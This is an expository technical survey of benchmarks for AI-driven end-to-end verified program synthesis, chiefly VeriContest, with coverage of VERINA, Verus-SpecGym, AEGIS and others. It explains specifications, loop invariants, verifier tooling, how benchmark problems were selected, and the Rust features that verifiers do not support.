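# Choosing difficulty and scope for benchmarks of end-to-end verified program synthesis

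## What end-to-end verified program synthesis asks for and how it is tested

End-to-end verified program synthesis is the task of turning an informal description of a programming problem into a formal specification of what the program must do, a program, and a machine-checked proof that the program meets the specification. The proof covers every input the specification allows, whereas ordinary tests run the program on only some inputs and can miss errors on the rest.

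Researchers measure how well AI systems do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a fixed way of marking the answers. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,006 problems from LeetCode and Codeforces, two websites where programmers practise and compete. The programs are written in Rust, and the proofs are written for Verus. Verus is a verifier, a tool that accepts or rejects proofs about programs. One of the LeetCode problems introduces most of the vocabulary.

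### One problem worked through

In LeetCode 34, the program receives an array of integers, `nums`, sorted in non-decreasing order, and a target value. It must return the first and last positions of the target, counting from 0, or [−1, −1] if the target is absent. For the array [2, 4, 4, 4, 9] and the target 4, the answer is [1, 3].

A specification usually has two parts. The precondition describes the inputs that the program has to handle, and the program may take it for granted. The postcondition relates the output to the input, and the program must make it true. Write n for the length of the array and [first, last] for the result. The precondition in VeriContest's reference specification, the one its authors treat as correct, comes to this:

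- n is at most 100,000, and the target and all elements lie between −10⁹ and 10⁹;
- nums[i] ≤ nums[j] whenever 0 ≤ i ≤ j < n.

The postcondition, slightly condensed:

- the result has exactly two entries, and each is either −1 or at least 0;
- first = −1 exactly when no element equals the target, and last = −1 exactly when first = −1;
- if first ≥ 0, then first < n, nums[first] = target, and either first = 0 or nums[first − 1] < target;
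- if last ≥ 0, then last < n, nums[last] = target, and either last = n − 1 or nums[last + 1] > target;
- if first ≥ 0, then first ≤ last.

Each boundary clause refers to only one neighbouring element. That is enough because the array is sorted, so if the element just before `first` is smaller than the target, everything before it is too. Xie and colleagues deliberately avoid specifications that tie the program to one algorithm. This one doesn't prescribe a search method, so a plain left-to-right scan would also satisfy it.

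The implementation, meaning the code that runs, can use binary search, which halves the range under consideration on every pass:

```
lo = 0, hi = n
while lo < hi:
    mid = lo + (hi - lo) / 2      (rounded down)
    if nums[mid] < target:   lo = mid + 1
    else:                    hi = mid
```

In the example, `hi` drops from 5 to 2 and then to 1, `lo` rises from 0 to 1, and the loop stops at position 1. Another loop, which uses ≤ instead of <, finds the first element greater than the target at position 4. The last occurrence of the target is one place before it.

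To prove that this works for every array, one needs a fact about the loop that does not depend on how many passes it makes. Such a fact is a loop invariant: a statement that holds before the loop starts and again after every pass. For the first search it is:

- 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi ≤ n;
- every element before position lo is less than the target;
- every element from position hi onward is at least the target.

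At the start lo = 0 and hi = n, so there are no elements before lo or from hi onward, and the invariant holds trivially. On each pass, if nums[mid] is less than the target, so is everything before it, because the array is sorted, and lo can safely move to mid + 1. Otherwise everything from mid onward is at least the target, and hi can safely move to mid. The loop stops because hi − lo shrinks on every pass and cannot fall below zero. At that point lo = hi, and the invariant splits the array there into elements below the target and elements at or above it. If lo < n and the element at lo equals the target, it is the first occurrence. Otherwise the target is absent.

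Finding a loop invariant is harder than checking one, because it must be strong enough to imply the postcondition and still hold after every pass. The introductory guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, illustrates this with a loop that only counts i up from 0 while i < n. With the invariant 0 ≤ i, Dafny cannot prove that i = n at the end, because the invariant allows i to exceed n. It rejects 0 ≤ i < n because the last pass sets i to n. The invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ n works.

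### Automatic solvers and proof assistants

Dafny and Verus automate most of the proof. They turn the program, its specification, and its invariants into logical formulas called verification conditions, which together imply that the program is correct. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, Z3 in both tools, then tries to prove each formula. The program's author guides the proof by writing invariants, intermediate assertions, and lemmas, which are auxiliary facts with their own proofs.

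Some of the conditions cover things a programmer might not consider part of the problem. The Verus guide has a function that multiplies an 8-bit number by 8 by doubling it three times. Verus rejects the function until a precondition restricts the input to the range from −16 to 15, because otherwise the result may not fit in 8 bits.

The solver can also fail on a correct program. For instance, it usually cannot carry out a proof by induction unless the proof's author sets one up. It can also miss small steps. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Dafny had the facts that two sequences agreed in length and in every element, but did not conclude that the sequences were equal until the proof contained assertions to that effect. *Propose, Solve, Verify*, a 2025 paper on training models with Verus, treats the verifier more generally as something that may reject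 acceptable programs. A rejected proof is therefore weak evidence that the code is wrong.

Lean, by contrast, is a proof assistant, in which the user writes the proof, normally as a series of commands called tactics. The tactics assemble a complete proof object, which a small program called the kernel then checks. (The manual of Rocq, another proof assistant, describes the same division between tactics and kernel.) Anyone who relies on the result must trust the kernel but not the tactics, however elaborate. The Lean reference manual stresses that the kernel is small enough for other people to write their own versions. *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that anyone who runs the compiled program must also trust the compiler.

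Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) chose Lean for *VERINA*, a benchmark of 189 problems, partly because its explicit steps show a model where its proof failed, whereas an SMT solver is close to a black box. In Lean, whoever writes the proof must supply more of the argument. The same ideas apply in Verus, which uses an SMT solver, and a proof about binary search needs an invariant in either language. But a proof score in Lean does not measure the same amount of work as one in Verus.

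Both kinds of tool let an author skip part of an unfinished proof, using `assume` in Verus or `sorry` in Lean. A Verus program that assumes something false can then "prove" that 2 + 2 = 5. Benchmarks therefore have to disallow these commands. VeriContest runs Verus with an option that forbids commands like `assume`, and VERINA marks any proof that contains `sorry` as a failure.

### When the specification itself is wrong

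A proof shows that a program satisfies its specification. The proof is worth little if the specification is wrong, so a benchmark has to evaluate the specification too. Xie and colleagues require a specification to be sound, meaning that every correct program satisfies it, and complete, meaning that no incorrect program does.

The Dafny guide uses the example of a program that should return the absolute value y of a number x. It begins with the postcondition 0 ≤ y, then replaces the whole program with `y := 0`, which Dafny accepts. That postcondition is sound but incomplete, because every correct program satisfies it but so do some incorrect ones. The postcondition 0 < y would be unsound, because a correct program returns 0 when x is 0.

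VeriContest's draft specification for LeetCode 34 had a fault of this sort. It did not require each entry of the answer to be −1 or at least 0. The clauses about boundaries apply only "if first ≥ 0" or "if last ≥ 0", so the answer [−9, −8] satisfied all of them for an array that contains the target.

Preconditions can go wrong in the same two ways, and papers disagree on what to call each one. One VERINA problem asks for the removal of the element at position k from an array s, and the correct precondition is k < size of s. If a model writes k < size − 1, it excludes the last element, and a program that mishandles that element will pass. If it writes k < size + 1, the program has to cope with a position that does not exist. VeriContest calls the first mistake incompleteness and the second unsoundness, as do *SpecRL* (2026) and *SWE-Proof* (2026). VERINA uses the two names the other way round,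 as do *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) and *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Anyone comparing "soundness" figures across these papers should check the definitions first. "Too strict" (shuts out correct programs) and "too loose" (lets in wrong ones) are safer terms.

Silva and colleagues offer a test for looseness that needs no reference specification. They call a specification weak if two programs can both verify against it and yet return different outputs for the same valid input. One of their examples is a specification labelled strong in an existing benchmark. The task is to work out how many rungs to add to a ladder, but the postcondition requires only that the answer be at least 0, so a program that always returns 0 verifies. Weakness in this sense is not always a fault, because when a problem has several acceptable answers, a correct specification has to allow them all.

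### The four tasks

Benchmarks usually separate the writing of the specification, the code and the proof, and then set all three together. In VeriContest the tasks look like this:

| Task | What the model receives | What it writes | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The problem description | Precondition and postcondition | The precondition is equivalent to the reference; the postcondition accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones in tests |
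| Code | The description, the reference specification, or both | A Rust program | The program passes every test, within one second each |
| Proof | The reference specification and code | Invariants, assertions, lemmas | Verus accepts the proof, and the specification and code are unchanged |
| End to end | The description only | All of the above | The specification and the code pass their checks, and Verus accepts the proof |

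The requirements in the last row differ between benchmarks, even though the name is the same. In VeriContest, the model proves its code correct against its own specification, and a separate check compares that specification with the reference. Ye and colleagues instead require a proof against the reference specification, so that a model cannot make the proof trivial by writing code and a specification that are nearly identical. *VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) counts a task as passed when the verification tool reports no errors, and the model separately rates whether its own specification fits the problem. A task with a loose specification can therefore pass in *VerifyThisBench* when it would fail in the other two benchmarks.

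End-to-end success requires every part to succeed on the same problem, so high averages on the parts do not guarantee it. Suppose a system can specify six problems out of ten and prove two. It may finish two, one or none, depending on how many of the two it can prove are among the six it can specify. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, wrote correct code for 97.51% of VeriContest's problems, correct specifications for 57.16% and accepted proofs for 13.82%, with one attempt at each. It solved 6.76%, or 68 problems, end to end. If the three abilities were independent, multiplying the rates would predict about 7.7%, which is close to the measured rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same calculation gives 2.2%, but the measured rate was 3.48%, probably because the successes cluster on the same easy problems. The comparison is rough because the end-to-end task requires the model to prove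 its own code correct, and that code may be easier or harder to reason about than the reference code.

### Counting attempts

All of those percentages are pass@1 scores, meaning the share of problems that a system solves with a single output. Under pass@k, a problem counts as solved if at least one of k independent outputs is correct. This is a fair way to score proofs because the verifier can identify a correct proof without human help.

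Repair is another way to use the same number of attempts. The model receives its failed proof and the verifier's error messages, then tries again. Repair@k is the share of problems solved within k such rounds. Deng and colleagues gave each model one attempt from the task description alone, then four more with the error messages. Ye and colleagues compared repair with fresh sampling at equal numbers of attempts and found that repair reliably did better.

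A coding agent is a language model inside software that lets it edit files, run tools such as the verifier, read the results and choose its next step, often many times in a row. Xie and colleagues used one, GitHub Copilot running GPT-5.3-Codex, to help write VeriContest's specifications, programs and proofs. But the ten models in their main results each answered a single prompt. The 6.76% figure therefore measures what one model wrote in one go, and doesn't show the limit of what an agent could do with the same problems.

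### Why the choice of problems matters

Problems that every system solves, or that none solves, don't help distinguish the systems. If two systems attempt 100 problems, both solve 60 and both fail 30, any difference between their scores comes from the remaining 10. Xie and colleagues compare models with McNemar's test, which uses only problems like those 10, where one model succeeds and the other fails.

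Some verification benchmarks have proved too easy for models and others too hard. Deng and colleagues built theirs from 154 tasks set at an annual contest for human experts, partly because models had reportedly solved up to 97.8% of the tasks in earlier suites, which supplied the specification or asked only for missing proof steps. No model solved more than 4% of the new tasks at the first attempt. Scores vary as widely within VeriContest, where four models score between 93% and 98% at writing code from the description, but six of the ten models score below 1.5% end to end.

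Designers therefore look for problems in between. Xie and colleagues say they focused on ones that are "challenging but still feasible for end-to-end verification", and they screened out candidates that Verus could not handle or that they could not prove in the time they allowed. A problem that no system solves may be very hard, or it may be impossible, for example because its reference specification contradicts the reference code. A reference proof shows that a problem can be solved. VERINA has reference proofs for 46 of its 189 problems. VeriContest has them for all 1,006, so it contains no problem that its builders and their agent failed to prove.

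## How a pool of programming problems is narrowed to a benchmark

Xie and colleagues narrowed 9,168 eligible problems to the 1,006 in VeriContest. Most of the others never reached a proof attempt. Some needed things that Verus cannot handle, and thousands were left out only because nobody looked at them. A VeriContest score is evidence about the kind of problem that remained, so knowing why the others were left out helps in interpreting it.

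### VeriContest's selection, step by step

The team began by verifying 91 seed problems by hand, 81 from LeetCode and 10 from Codeforces. A coding agent then did much of the work, and people reviewed its output.

The team first excluded LeetCode's premium problems, which are open only to paying subscribers, leaving a pool of 3,106. On Codeforces, which gives problems a numerical difficulty rating, it set a cap of 1,900, leaving 6,062 problems.

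The agent then screened problems by reading each one's description and five solutions from the site's users, and judging whether the problem was suitable for Verus. The solutions help because a description doesn't always show what a program will need. For example, a problem may ask only for a single number, but the usual ways of computing it may all rely on a data structure that is hard to verify. The agent screened the whole LeetCode pool but only 548 of the Codeforces problems, about 9% of those eligible.

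For each problem that passed the screening, the agent and the human experts had limited time to produce a specification, a Rust program that the website's judge accepted, and a proof that Verus accepted. They dropped the problem if they ran out of time.

Experts reviewed the specifications and corrected 132 of them, about one for every eight problems in the finished benchmark. The team also tested the postconditions on deliberately wrong outputs to find any that were too loose.

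| Stage | LeetCode | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 3,106 | 6,062 |
| Screened | 3,106 | 548 |
| Excluded at screening | 2,153 | 141 |
| Attempted | 953 | 407 |
| Failed | 231 | 123 |
| Accepted | 722 | 284 |

Screening removed 69% of the LeetCode problems but only 26% of the Codeforces problems that reached it. This is probably partly because the rating cap had already removed the hardest Codeforces problems, while LeetCode had no such cap, and partly because some LeetCode programs receive a ready-made linked list or binary tree, whereas Codeforces programs read plain text. Among the problems that passed screening, the failure rates were much closer, at 24% of LeetCode attempts and 30% of Codeforces attempts.

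Across both sites, screening removed 2,294 problems and failed attempts removed 354, so the agent's advance judgement shaped the benchmark far more than failure to find a proof did. If the agent let an unsuitable problem through, the failed attempt would expose the mistake, but wrongly excluding a provable problem would go unnoticed unless someone went back to check.

### Expressing, proving and checking

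A candidate problem can be excluded because the verifier cannot express it, because nobody manages to prove it, or because there is no practical way to check a model's answer. The stages in the table don't match these reasons exactly. Screening, for example, covered both language features that Verus does not support and data structures that Verus can express but that are hard to reason about.

Whether a problem can be expressed depends on the tool. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated all of VeriContest into Lean in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*. Their tools could not translate the specification or the code of 27 problems until the team rewrote part of it. All 27 had already passed a selection for Verus. A benchmark built for Lean from the same pool would probably have left out some of VeriContest's problems and included others that VeriContest rejected.

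"Failed" in the table means that one team, with one agent and a time limit, did not find a proof. By October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues had used Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than the one that helped to build VeriContest, to prove every problem in the benchmark in Lean. But they started from the finished list, so their result doesn't cover the 354 problems that the original team failed to prove. A newer agent may well be able to prove some of those.

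A problem with a good proof can still be awkward to grade. If it asks for any arrangement that satisfies some condition, a model's answer may be correct but differ from the stored one, so evaluators can't rely on comparing the two. They need a small program, written for that problem alone, that decides whether an answer is acceptable.

The first version of VeriContest, from May 2026, left such problems out. It covered 946 problems, 690 from LeetCode and 256 from Codeforces. According to Serbanuta and colleagues, the project's repository held 61 more that were verified in the same way but excluded because their outputs needed a judge of this kind. A later reorganisation of the repository reduced the total from 1,007 to 1,006. The revised version of November 2026 evaluates all 1,006.

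GPT-5.5's scores changed between the two versions:

| Task | 946 problems | 1,006 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Code from the description | 92.18% | 97.51% |
| Specification | 48.31% | 57.16% |
| Proof | 13.95% | 13.82% |
| End to end | 5.29% | 6.76% |

GPT-5.5's score on writing code rose from 872 of 946 problems (92.18%) to 981 of 1,006 (97.51%). Even if it had solved every added problem, nearly fifty of the new successes would have to come from problems that were already in the benchmark. Corrected specifications, changes to the tests or differences between runs could explain these. The proof score hardly changed, from 132 problems to 139. Anyone comparing a new system with a published VeriContest score should check that both scores come from the same version of the benchmark.

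Xie and colleagues also offer a smaller set, VeriContest Lite, for people who cannot run all 1,006 problems, and they filter it almost entirely for ease of checking. They exclude a problem if its description contains images or links or refers to another problem, if it needs its own output checker, or if the reference program takes more than half a second on any test. From the remaining 914, they draw 300 to match the full benchmark's mix of sources, difficulty levels and proof lengths. Across ten models and six task settings, no score on Lite differs from the full score by more than 2.92 percentage points. This doesn't prove that the filters had no effect of their own, because the sampling deliberately restored the original mix, but any effect was small.

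*Verus-SpecGym*, by contrast, selects problems almost entirely by how easily answers can be checked. Its benchmark asks models only for specifications, so a problem could be included without anyone proving a program correct. The team collected about 10,000 Codeforces problems and kept 581. The main requirement was a supply of "hacks", which are inputs that one competitor submits to break another's solution. A hack that breaks a solution provides a wrong output that a good specification should reject, and a hack that violates the problem's rules provides an invalid input. The team dropped problems from before Codeforces had hacks and problems with floating-point numbers, which it says Verus cannot reason about. It also dropped any problem with fewer than five tests in any of four groups (valid inputs, invalid inputs, right outputs and wrong outputs).

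This avoids the limit that proof effort places on difficulty in VeriContest, because a problem can enter however hard its solution would be to verify. It probably introduces a different bias, towards problems that had enough competitors and awkward edge cases to collect a good number of hacks. It also gives less assurance that every task can be done. For at least 86% of the problems, at least one model wrote a specification that passed all the tests. The rest may include problems that are very hard, or whose correct specification the checking software cannot run.

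### From 2,900 tasks to 73

Yu and Martins (2026), in *Diversifying to Verify*, narrowed their pool much further, and for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether the way a program is written affects how easily a machine can verify it. For each task, they had a model write four versions, one for each combination of arrays or lists with loops or recursion, then tried to prove each version correct in Why3, a verifier that passes verification conditions to several automatic solvers.

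Their pool already lacked some LeetCode problems before verification was considered. Xia, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *LeetCodeDataset*, counted about 3,505 problems on LeetCode in March 2025, of which 3,115 accepted solutions in Python. They kept 2,869. They left out, among others, problems that require several functions, because judging the answers takes special code that was neither public nor easy to write. Problems about designing a data structure usually require several functions, so anyone who builds on the dataset starts without most of them.

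Yu and Martins cut this pool in three steps:

- They kept tasks about simple values and sequences of integers, and dropped strings, trees, floating-point numbers and anything else that would need extra modelling in Why3. About 1,000 tasks remained.
- A language model helped to pick out tasks that seemed expressible with arithmetic and properties of integer sequences, and that could plausibly be programmed in several ways. About 150 remained.
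- GPT-5.5 wrote a specification of each task for arrays and another for lists. A task stayed in only if Why3 found both well formed and could prove that they agreed with a handful of worked examples. The model had one chance to repair a failure. This left 73.

Tasks had to allow several kinds of program because the experiment needs four versions to compare, a requirement unrelated to difficulty. The last step, however, does select on ability. It removed about half of the remaining tasks because the model had not produced two acceptable specifications for them. The final set therefore can't measure how well models write specifications, and Yu and Martins say that the 73 should not count as a success rate for that stage.

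None of the steps required a finished proof. After two rounds of repair, the system had verified at least one version of 49 tasks (67%) and no version of the other 24. Unlike VeriContest's problems, these 24 are not guaranteed to have a proof. Many of the failed attempts seem to have come close, though, since 62 of the 138 programs left unverified across all the tasks had only one main goal left to prove. Yu and Martins finished one of these proofs by hand, adding lemmas without changing the program or weakening its specification.

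They describe the set as "intentionally biased toward SMT-friendly data types", and also towards tasks with manageable specifications. This bias has little effect on their own question, because all four versions of a task come from the same set. But the 67% can't be read as a success rate on LeetCode, because the 73 tasks are about 2.5% of the dataset they came from, and all are problems about integers and sequences of integers that a model had already specified successfully twice.

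### What a VeriContest score covers

VeriContest's LeetCode problems make up a larger share of their pool, 722 of 3,106, or 23%. They represent the free LeetCode problems that an agent considered suitable for Verus and that the team then proved within its time limit. If a system solved all 722, its success rate on the whole pool could be anywhere from 23% to 100%, because the benchmark leaves out the other problems. Counting the excluded problems as failures would be wrong, since a system that works in another language might solve many of them.

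The 284 Codeforces problems are under 5% of the 6,062 eligible ones, mostly because the team screened only 548. Of those, 52% ended up in the benchmark. If the 548 were typical of the pool, about 3,100 of the eligible problems would have qualified. The benchmark has no Codeforces problems rated above 1,900, so a good score on the Codeforces part is no evidence about them.

Xie and colleagues aim for problems that are challenging but feasible. Screening removes problems that look infeasible, and the proof attempt removes those that turn out to be. No stage removes problems for being too easy, and LeetCode labels half of the 722 problems "Easy".

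LeetCode supplies 72% of the benchmark partly because the agent screened all eligible LeetCode problems but only a small part of the Codeforces pool. If the agent had screened both pools in full, with the same success rates, Codeforces problems would outnumber LeetCode problems by more than four to one, and the overall score would mostly measure performance on Codeforces.

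## Language features that the verifier does not support

Xie and colleagues sort the 2,294 problems that they excluded at screening into four groups:

| Reason for exclusion | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported language features | 1,019 | 44.4% |
| Complex data structures | 897 | 39.1% |
| SQL, shell or concurrency tasks | 200 | 8.7% |
| Hidden LeetCode structures | 178 | 7.8% |

Tasks that ask for SQL database queries or shell scripts don't call for a Rust program, so no improvement to Verus would bring them into the benchmark. The hidden structures are probably the linked lists and binary trees that LeetCode passes to some programs already built.

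The 1,019 problems in the first row need Rust features that Verus doesn't support. Xie and colleagues give floating-point arithmetic as an example but don't break the number down by feature, so we can't tell how many problems would return if Verus supported a given feature.

### Why a verifier covers only part of a language

A language feature is harder to support in a verifier than in a compiler, which only has to translate the feature into instructions that a computer can run. The verifier needs a mathematical model of what the feature does on every possible input, and rules for reasoning with the model that a solver or a person can apply in reasonable time.

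Rust's signed 32-bit integers are easy for a verifier to support. It can model them as whole numbers from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1 and require a proof that each result stays in that range. SMT solvers handle most of this arithmetic well. Other features have models that are too slow for the solver or that conflict with assumptions elsewhere in the verifier. Some are missing only because nobody has taken the time to add them. According to Verus' *Supported Rust Features*, last updated in June 2024, an unsupported feature "might be genuinely hard, or it might just be low priority".

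### Floating-point numbers

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. In the common 64-bit format, 0.1 + 0.2 does not equal 0.3, so a proof can't rely on ordinary algebra. The IEEE 754 standard defines the result of each basic operation exactly, which gives verifiers a model, but one that is awkward to use in proofs.

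*Verifying Floating-Point Programs in Stainless* (Gilot, Bergström and Darulova, 2026) describes the difficulties of adding floating point to Stainless, a verifier for Scala. The special value NaN ("not a number"), which results from operations such as taking the square root of −1, is not equal to itself. Stainless's reasoning about generic types relied on every value being equal to itself, so without a fix it could have proved the false statement that NaN equals NaN. The solver's version of an operation can also differ from Scala's. The remainder of 14.5 divided by 1.5 is 1.0 in Scala but −0.5 in the standard language of SMT solvers, which rounds the quotient to the nearest whole number instead of down. The team left that operation out.

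Solvers are also slow with floating-point numbers and have no built-in sine or exponential. Gilot and colleagues therefore gave Stainless a library of proven facts, for example that a sine lies between −1 and 1. Stainless then found a proof or a counterexample for 82% of the 103 functions they took from public code. Most of the properties it checked concerned ranges, signs and special values.

On 16 March 2026, Hawblitzel (2026) merged *Support IEEE floating point SMT theory*, which lets Verus proofs use the solver's IEEE model. Verus' 2024 list, which marks floating point as unsupported, is therefore out of date. In Hawblitzel's example, Verus proves that if x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 4 and 8, their computed sum is between 5 and 10. The proof needs an added assumption that Rust's arithmetic follows IEEE on the machine used, so a benchmark designer would have to decide whether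 to allow that assumption.

Xie and colleagues' count of LeetCode problems dates from 13 March, three days before the change was merged, but the change may not make many of the excluded problems practical. LeetCode typically accepts a fractional answer if it is within 10⁻⁵ of the true one. Proving this requires bounding the rounding error that builds up over the whole computation, which is much harder than proving a range for one sum.

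Lean's support for proofs about floating-point numbers has grown. An earlier documentation page, *Init.Data.Float*, declares floating-point addition "opaque", which means Lean can run it but no proof can use what it computes. The current Lean reference describes a logical model for floating-point numbers, though some operations are still opaque.

### Closures and aliasing

A closure is a function written in the middle of a program that can use the variables around it. Wolff, Bílý and colleagues explain that closures are especially hard to verify when a call can change those variables. For example, if a closure adds 1 to a counter and returns the new value, two identical calls give different results. Its specification therefore has to mention the counter, which the calling code may not be able to access. A sorting function that accepts a closure for comparing elements needs a specification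 that works for any closure it might receive.

Wolff and colleagues developed a way to specify and verify closures in Rust, and Verus lists closures as supported. An older introduction to Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust programs into Lean and other proof assistants, rules out closures and nested loops. By May 2026, the limits listed for Aeneas no longer included closures, and the remaining limit on loops was code that exits several nested loops at once.

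Aliasing means that a program can reach the same memory in two ways. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in C. A function adds the number at address b to the number at address a, and the specification requires the number at b to stay the same. If a and b are the same address and the number there is 3, it becomes 6, which violates the specification. Frama-C, a verifier for C, proved four of the five conditions and timed out on the one about b. That condition is false unless a precondition requires the addresses to be different.

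In safe Rust, while a function can change a value through a reference, no other part of the program can read or change that value. *Aeneas* (Ho and Protzenko, 2022) uses this rule to turn a function that modifies its argument into a mathematical function that takes the old value and returns the new one, so proofs don't require reasoning about memory. The method doesn't cover code marked `unsafe` or types such as `RefCell`, which let several parts of a program share data and still change it.

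Verus also lists `RefCell` as unsupported, but points to alternatives in its own library. LeetCode's Rust template for binary trees wraps each node in a `RefCell`, which probably explains some of the 178 exclusions for hidden structures.

### Hash maps and concurrency

A hash map stores values under keys and finds each value by computing a number, the hash, from its key. Ideally, a proof could ignore the hashing and treat the map as a mathematical function from keys to values. This works only if the same key always produces the same hash, and if two keys count as equal only when they are identical.

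Verus' 2024 list marks the standard `HashMap` as unsupported. By June 2026, the Verus library had specifications for it, with axioms (statements accepted without proof) that integers and booleans behave properly as keys. For other key types, the programmer has to write an `assume`, which VeriContest forbids. A VeriContest solution could therefore use integers as keys in a standard hash map, but apparently not pairs, such as the coordinates of a square on a grid.

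Concurrency means that several threads, or sequences of instructions, run at the same time. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a shared counter that starts at 0. Each thread reads the counter, then writes back that number plus 1. These four steps can happen in six orders. In four of them, both threads read 0 before either writes, so the counter ends at 1 instead of 2. An ordinary loop invariant isn't enough here, because another thread can make it false between two steps. The proof also needs rules about which thread may use which data, and when.

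Aeneas doesn't support concurrent code yet. Verus supports threads, atomic operations and verified locks, but not the locks in Rust's standard library or asynchronous functions. VeriContest's exclusion of concurrency tasks is therefore not evidence that Verus can't verify concurrent programs. LeetCode's concurrency tasks ask the programmer to control the order in which threads act, which doesn't fit a specification that relates one output to one input.

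### Rewriting a problem instead of excluding it

Designers can sometimes keep a problem by rewriting it in a form that their tools accept. When Serbanuta and colleagues translated VeriContest into Lean with Rust-Prover, their verifier built on a modified Aeneas, they did this for 27 problems:

| Change | Problems | Reason | Evidence that the meaning stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings became bytes, in code and specification | 17 | No character type in the team's specification library | Preconditions allow only ASCII text; comparison tests; review |
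| A list of pairs became two lists of equal length, in code and specification | 5 | No pairs inside lists in that library | A one-to-one correspondence argued for each problem; comparison tests; review |
| A hash map or hash set became a vector, in code only | 2 | Hash maps bring in axioms that the team doesn't allow | An argument that the contents match at every step; review |
| A nested loop with an early return became a different loop, in code only | 1 | Aeneas could not translate its exits | Tests against the old code; review |
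| A floating-point square root became an integer one, in code only | 1 | No floating-point model | Tests against the old code; review |
| A simulated queue became a pair of counts, in a part of the specification | 1 | No way to build lists in that library | Proof by induction; 420,000 comparison tests; the benchmark's tests; review |

Gaps in the team's own specification library caused 23 of the 27 changes. These are "low priority" gaps, which a later version of the library could fill.

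Mistakes in a rewritten specification can go unnoticed, whereas mistakes in rewritten code should make the proof fail. It therefore makes sense that the evidence is strongest for the queue, whose specification changed most.

Representing strings as bytes did not change the string problems in any important way. Each ASCII character takes up one byte, so lengths and positions stay the same. This would not hold for general text, since "é" takes up two bytes in UTF-8. Splitting a list of pairs into two lists also loses no information. For example, [(3, 7), (5, 2)] becomes [3, 5] and [7, 2].

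The square root comes from LeetCode 3233, which asks how many numbers in a range are not squares of primes. The program needs the largest whole number whose square is at most r, where r can be up to 10⁹. The old code took a floating-point square root and dropped the fraction. The result would be wrong only if the root of a number just below a perfect square k² rounded up to k. But the root of k² − 1 is about 1/(2k) below k, which is at least 0.000015 here, and 64-bit floating-point numbers of this size are less than 10⁻¹¹ apart, so both versions give the same answer for every valid input. But the new proof doesn't involve floating-point reasoning, so it is not evidence that an agent could have verified the old code in Lean. Screening was also imperfect, since this problem got into VeriContest with a floating-point operation in its reference program.

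Using a vector in place of a hash map doesn't change the answers, but it may increase the running time, which the proof doesn't cover. If each lookup scans the vector from the start, an input of 100,000 numbers, which LeetCode 523 allows, could take about five billion steps.

The least clear case is LeetCode 1700, in which students queue for two kinds of sandwich and a student who doesn't want the top sandwich goes to the back. The original specification simulates the queue, while the new one counts how many students want each kind. The two are equivalent because the order of the queue doesn't affect how many students go without. But if the program also works by counting, as short solutions usually do, the main thing to prove is this fact. The team's separate induction would then have completed much of the proof before the agent started.

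Serbanuta and colleagues also checked the translation as a whole by running the Lean versions of 105 programs on 19,555 test cases. Every output matched the Rust program's. The benchmark's tests confirmed 658 of the 1,007 specifications. The team reviewed or separately checked 211 of the others and found no errors, which seems to leave 138 without either check.

### Different tools admit different problems

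*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, which also uses Aeneas and turns LeetCode problems into proof tasks about translated Rust programs. The prover receives a program and a statement about it and has to prove or disprove the statement, so AEGIS doesn't test end-to-end synthesis.

In AEGIS, a coding agent first writes a Rust solution that must pass the stored tests. Aeneas translates it into Lean, and Lean runs the translation on the same inputs. The program enters the collection only if all the outputs match. Of 2,356 problems attempted, 2,045 (87%) passed.

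Lean's functions can't change a vector in place, so the Lean translation of a Rust program has to build a new one. Suppose the Rust program adds 1 to the middle element of [4, 7, 9]. The Lean version gets the element, 7, and a function that turns any number y into [4, y, 9]. It applies this function to 8 to get [4, 8, 9]. In the translation, any operation that could overflow or read past the end of a vector returns either a value or an explicit failure, and a proof that the program works has to show that the failure never happens.

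AEGIS includes problems that ask for a single function on integers, booleans, lists, strings, trees or linked lists. It excludes classes that store information between calls, hash tables, closures, nested references and unrestricted aliasing. It also includes a few floating-point problems and checks that their Rust and Lean outputs agree within a tolerance. It excludes closures even though they are no longer a listed limitation of Aeneas, perhaps because the rest of the pipeline must also support every feature.

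AEGIS includes tree problems by rewriting the trees so that each node owns its children directly, without a `RefCell`. The result in Lean is an ordinary recursive data type. Problems usually solved with a hash table can also be included if the agent finds another solution, such as sorting. VeriContest's agent judged suitability partly from five popular solutions, so it may have rejected some problems that a less common solution would have made suitable.

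The 2,045 programs correspond to about 71% of the 2,869 problems in AEGIS's source dataset, while VeriContest's screening kept 31% of its LeetCode pool. The tools explain only part of this difference, because AEGIS can include a program before anyone has proved anything about it, whereas Xie and colleagues needed problems they could expect to prove.

Qian and colleagues took the opposite approach in VeriCodeBench. They wrote 100 problems for each of four languages, around what that language's verifier can handle. Models write the specification and then the program, and a problem counts as solved if the verifier accepts the program and the specification covers every requirement on a hidden list. Claude Sonnet 5, with one attempt and no repair, did as follows:

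| Language | Verifier | What the problems involve | Programs verified | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Frama-C | Pointers, aliasing, memory buffers | 73 | 30 |
| Java | OpenJML | Objects, null values, exceptions | 90 | 65 |
| Rust | Verus | Vectors, borrowing, optional values | 96 | 68 |
| Python | Nagini | Typed functions, lists, dictionaries | 79 | 76 |

The Python and C problems are not translations of one another, so these figures don't show that the model is better at verifying Python than C. Qian and colleagues say that differences between languages reflect both the tasks and the tools. The C score is low mostly because 43 of the programs that Frama-C accepted had incomplete specifications.

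The Rust problems use the same verifier as VeriContest but are much smaller, such as checking whether a number is even or removing one element from a vector. Their smaller size probably explains most of the gap between Claude Sonnet 5's 68% here and the best end-to-end score on VeriContest, 6.76%, although Xie and colleagues did not test this model.

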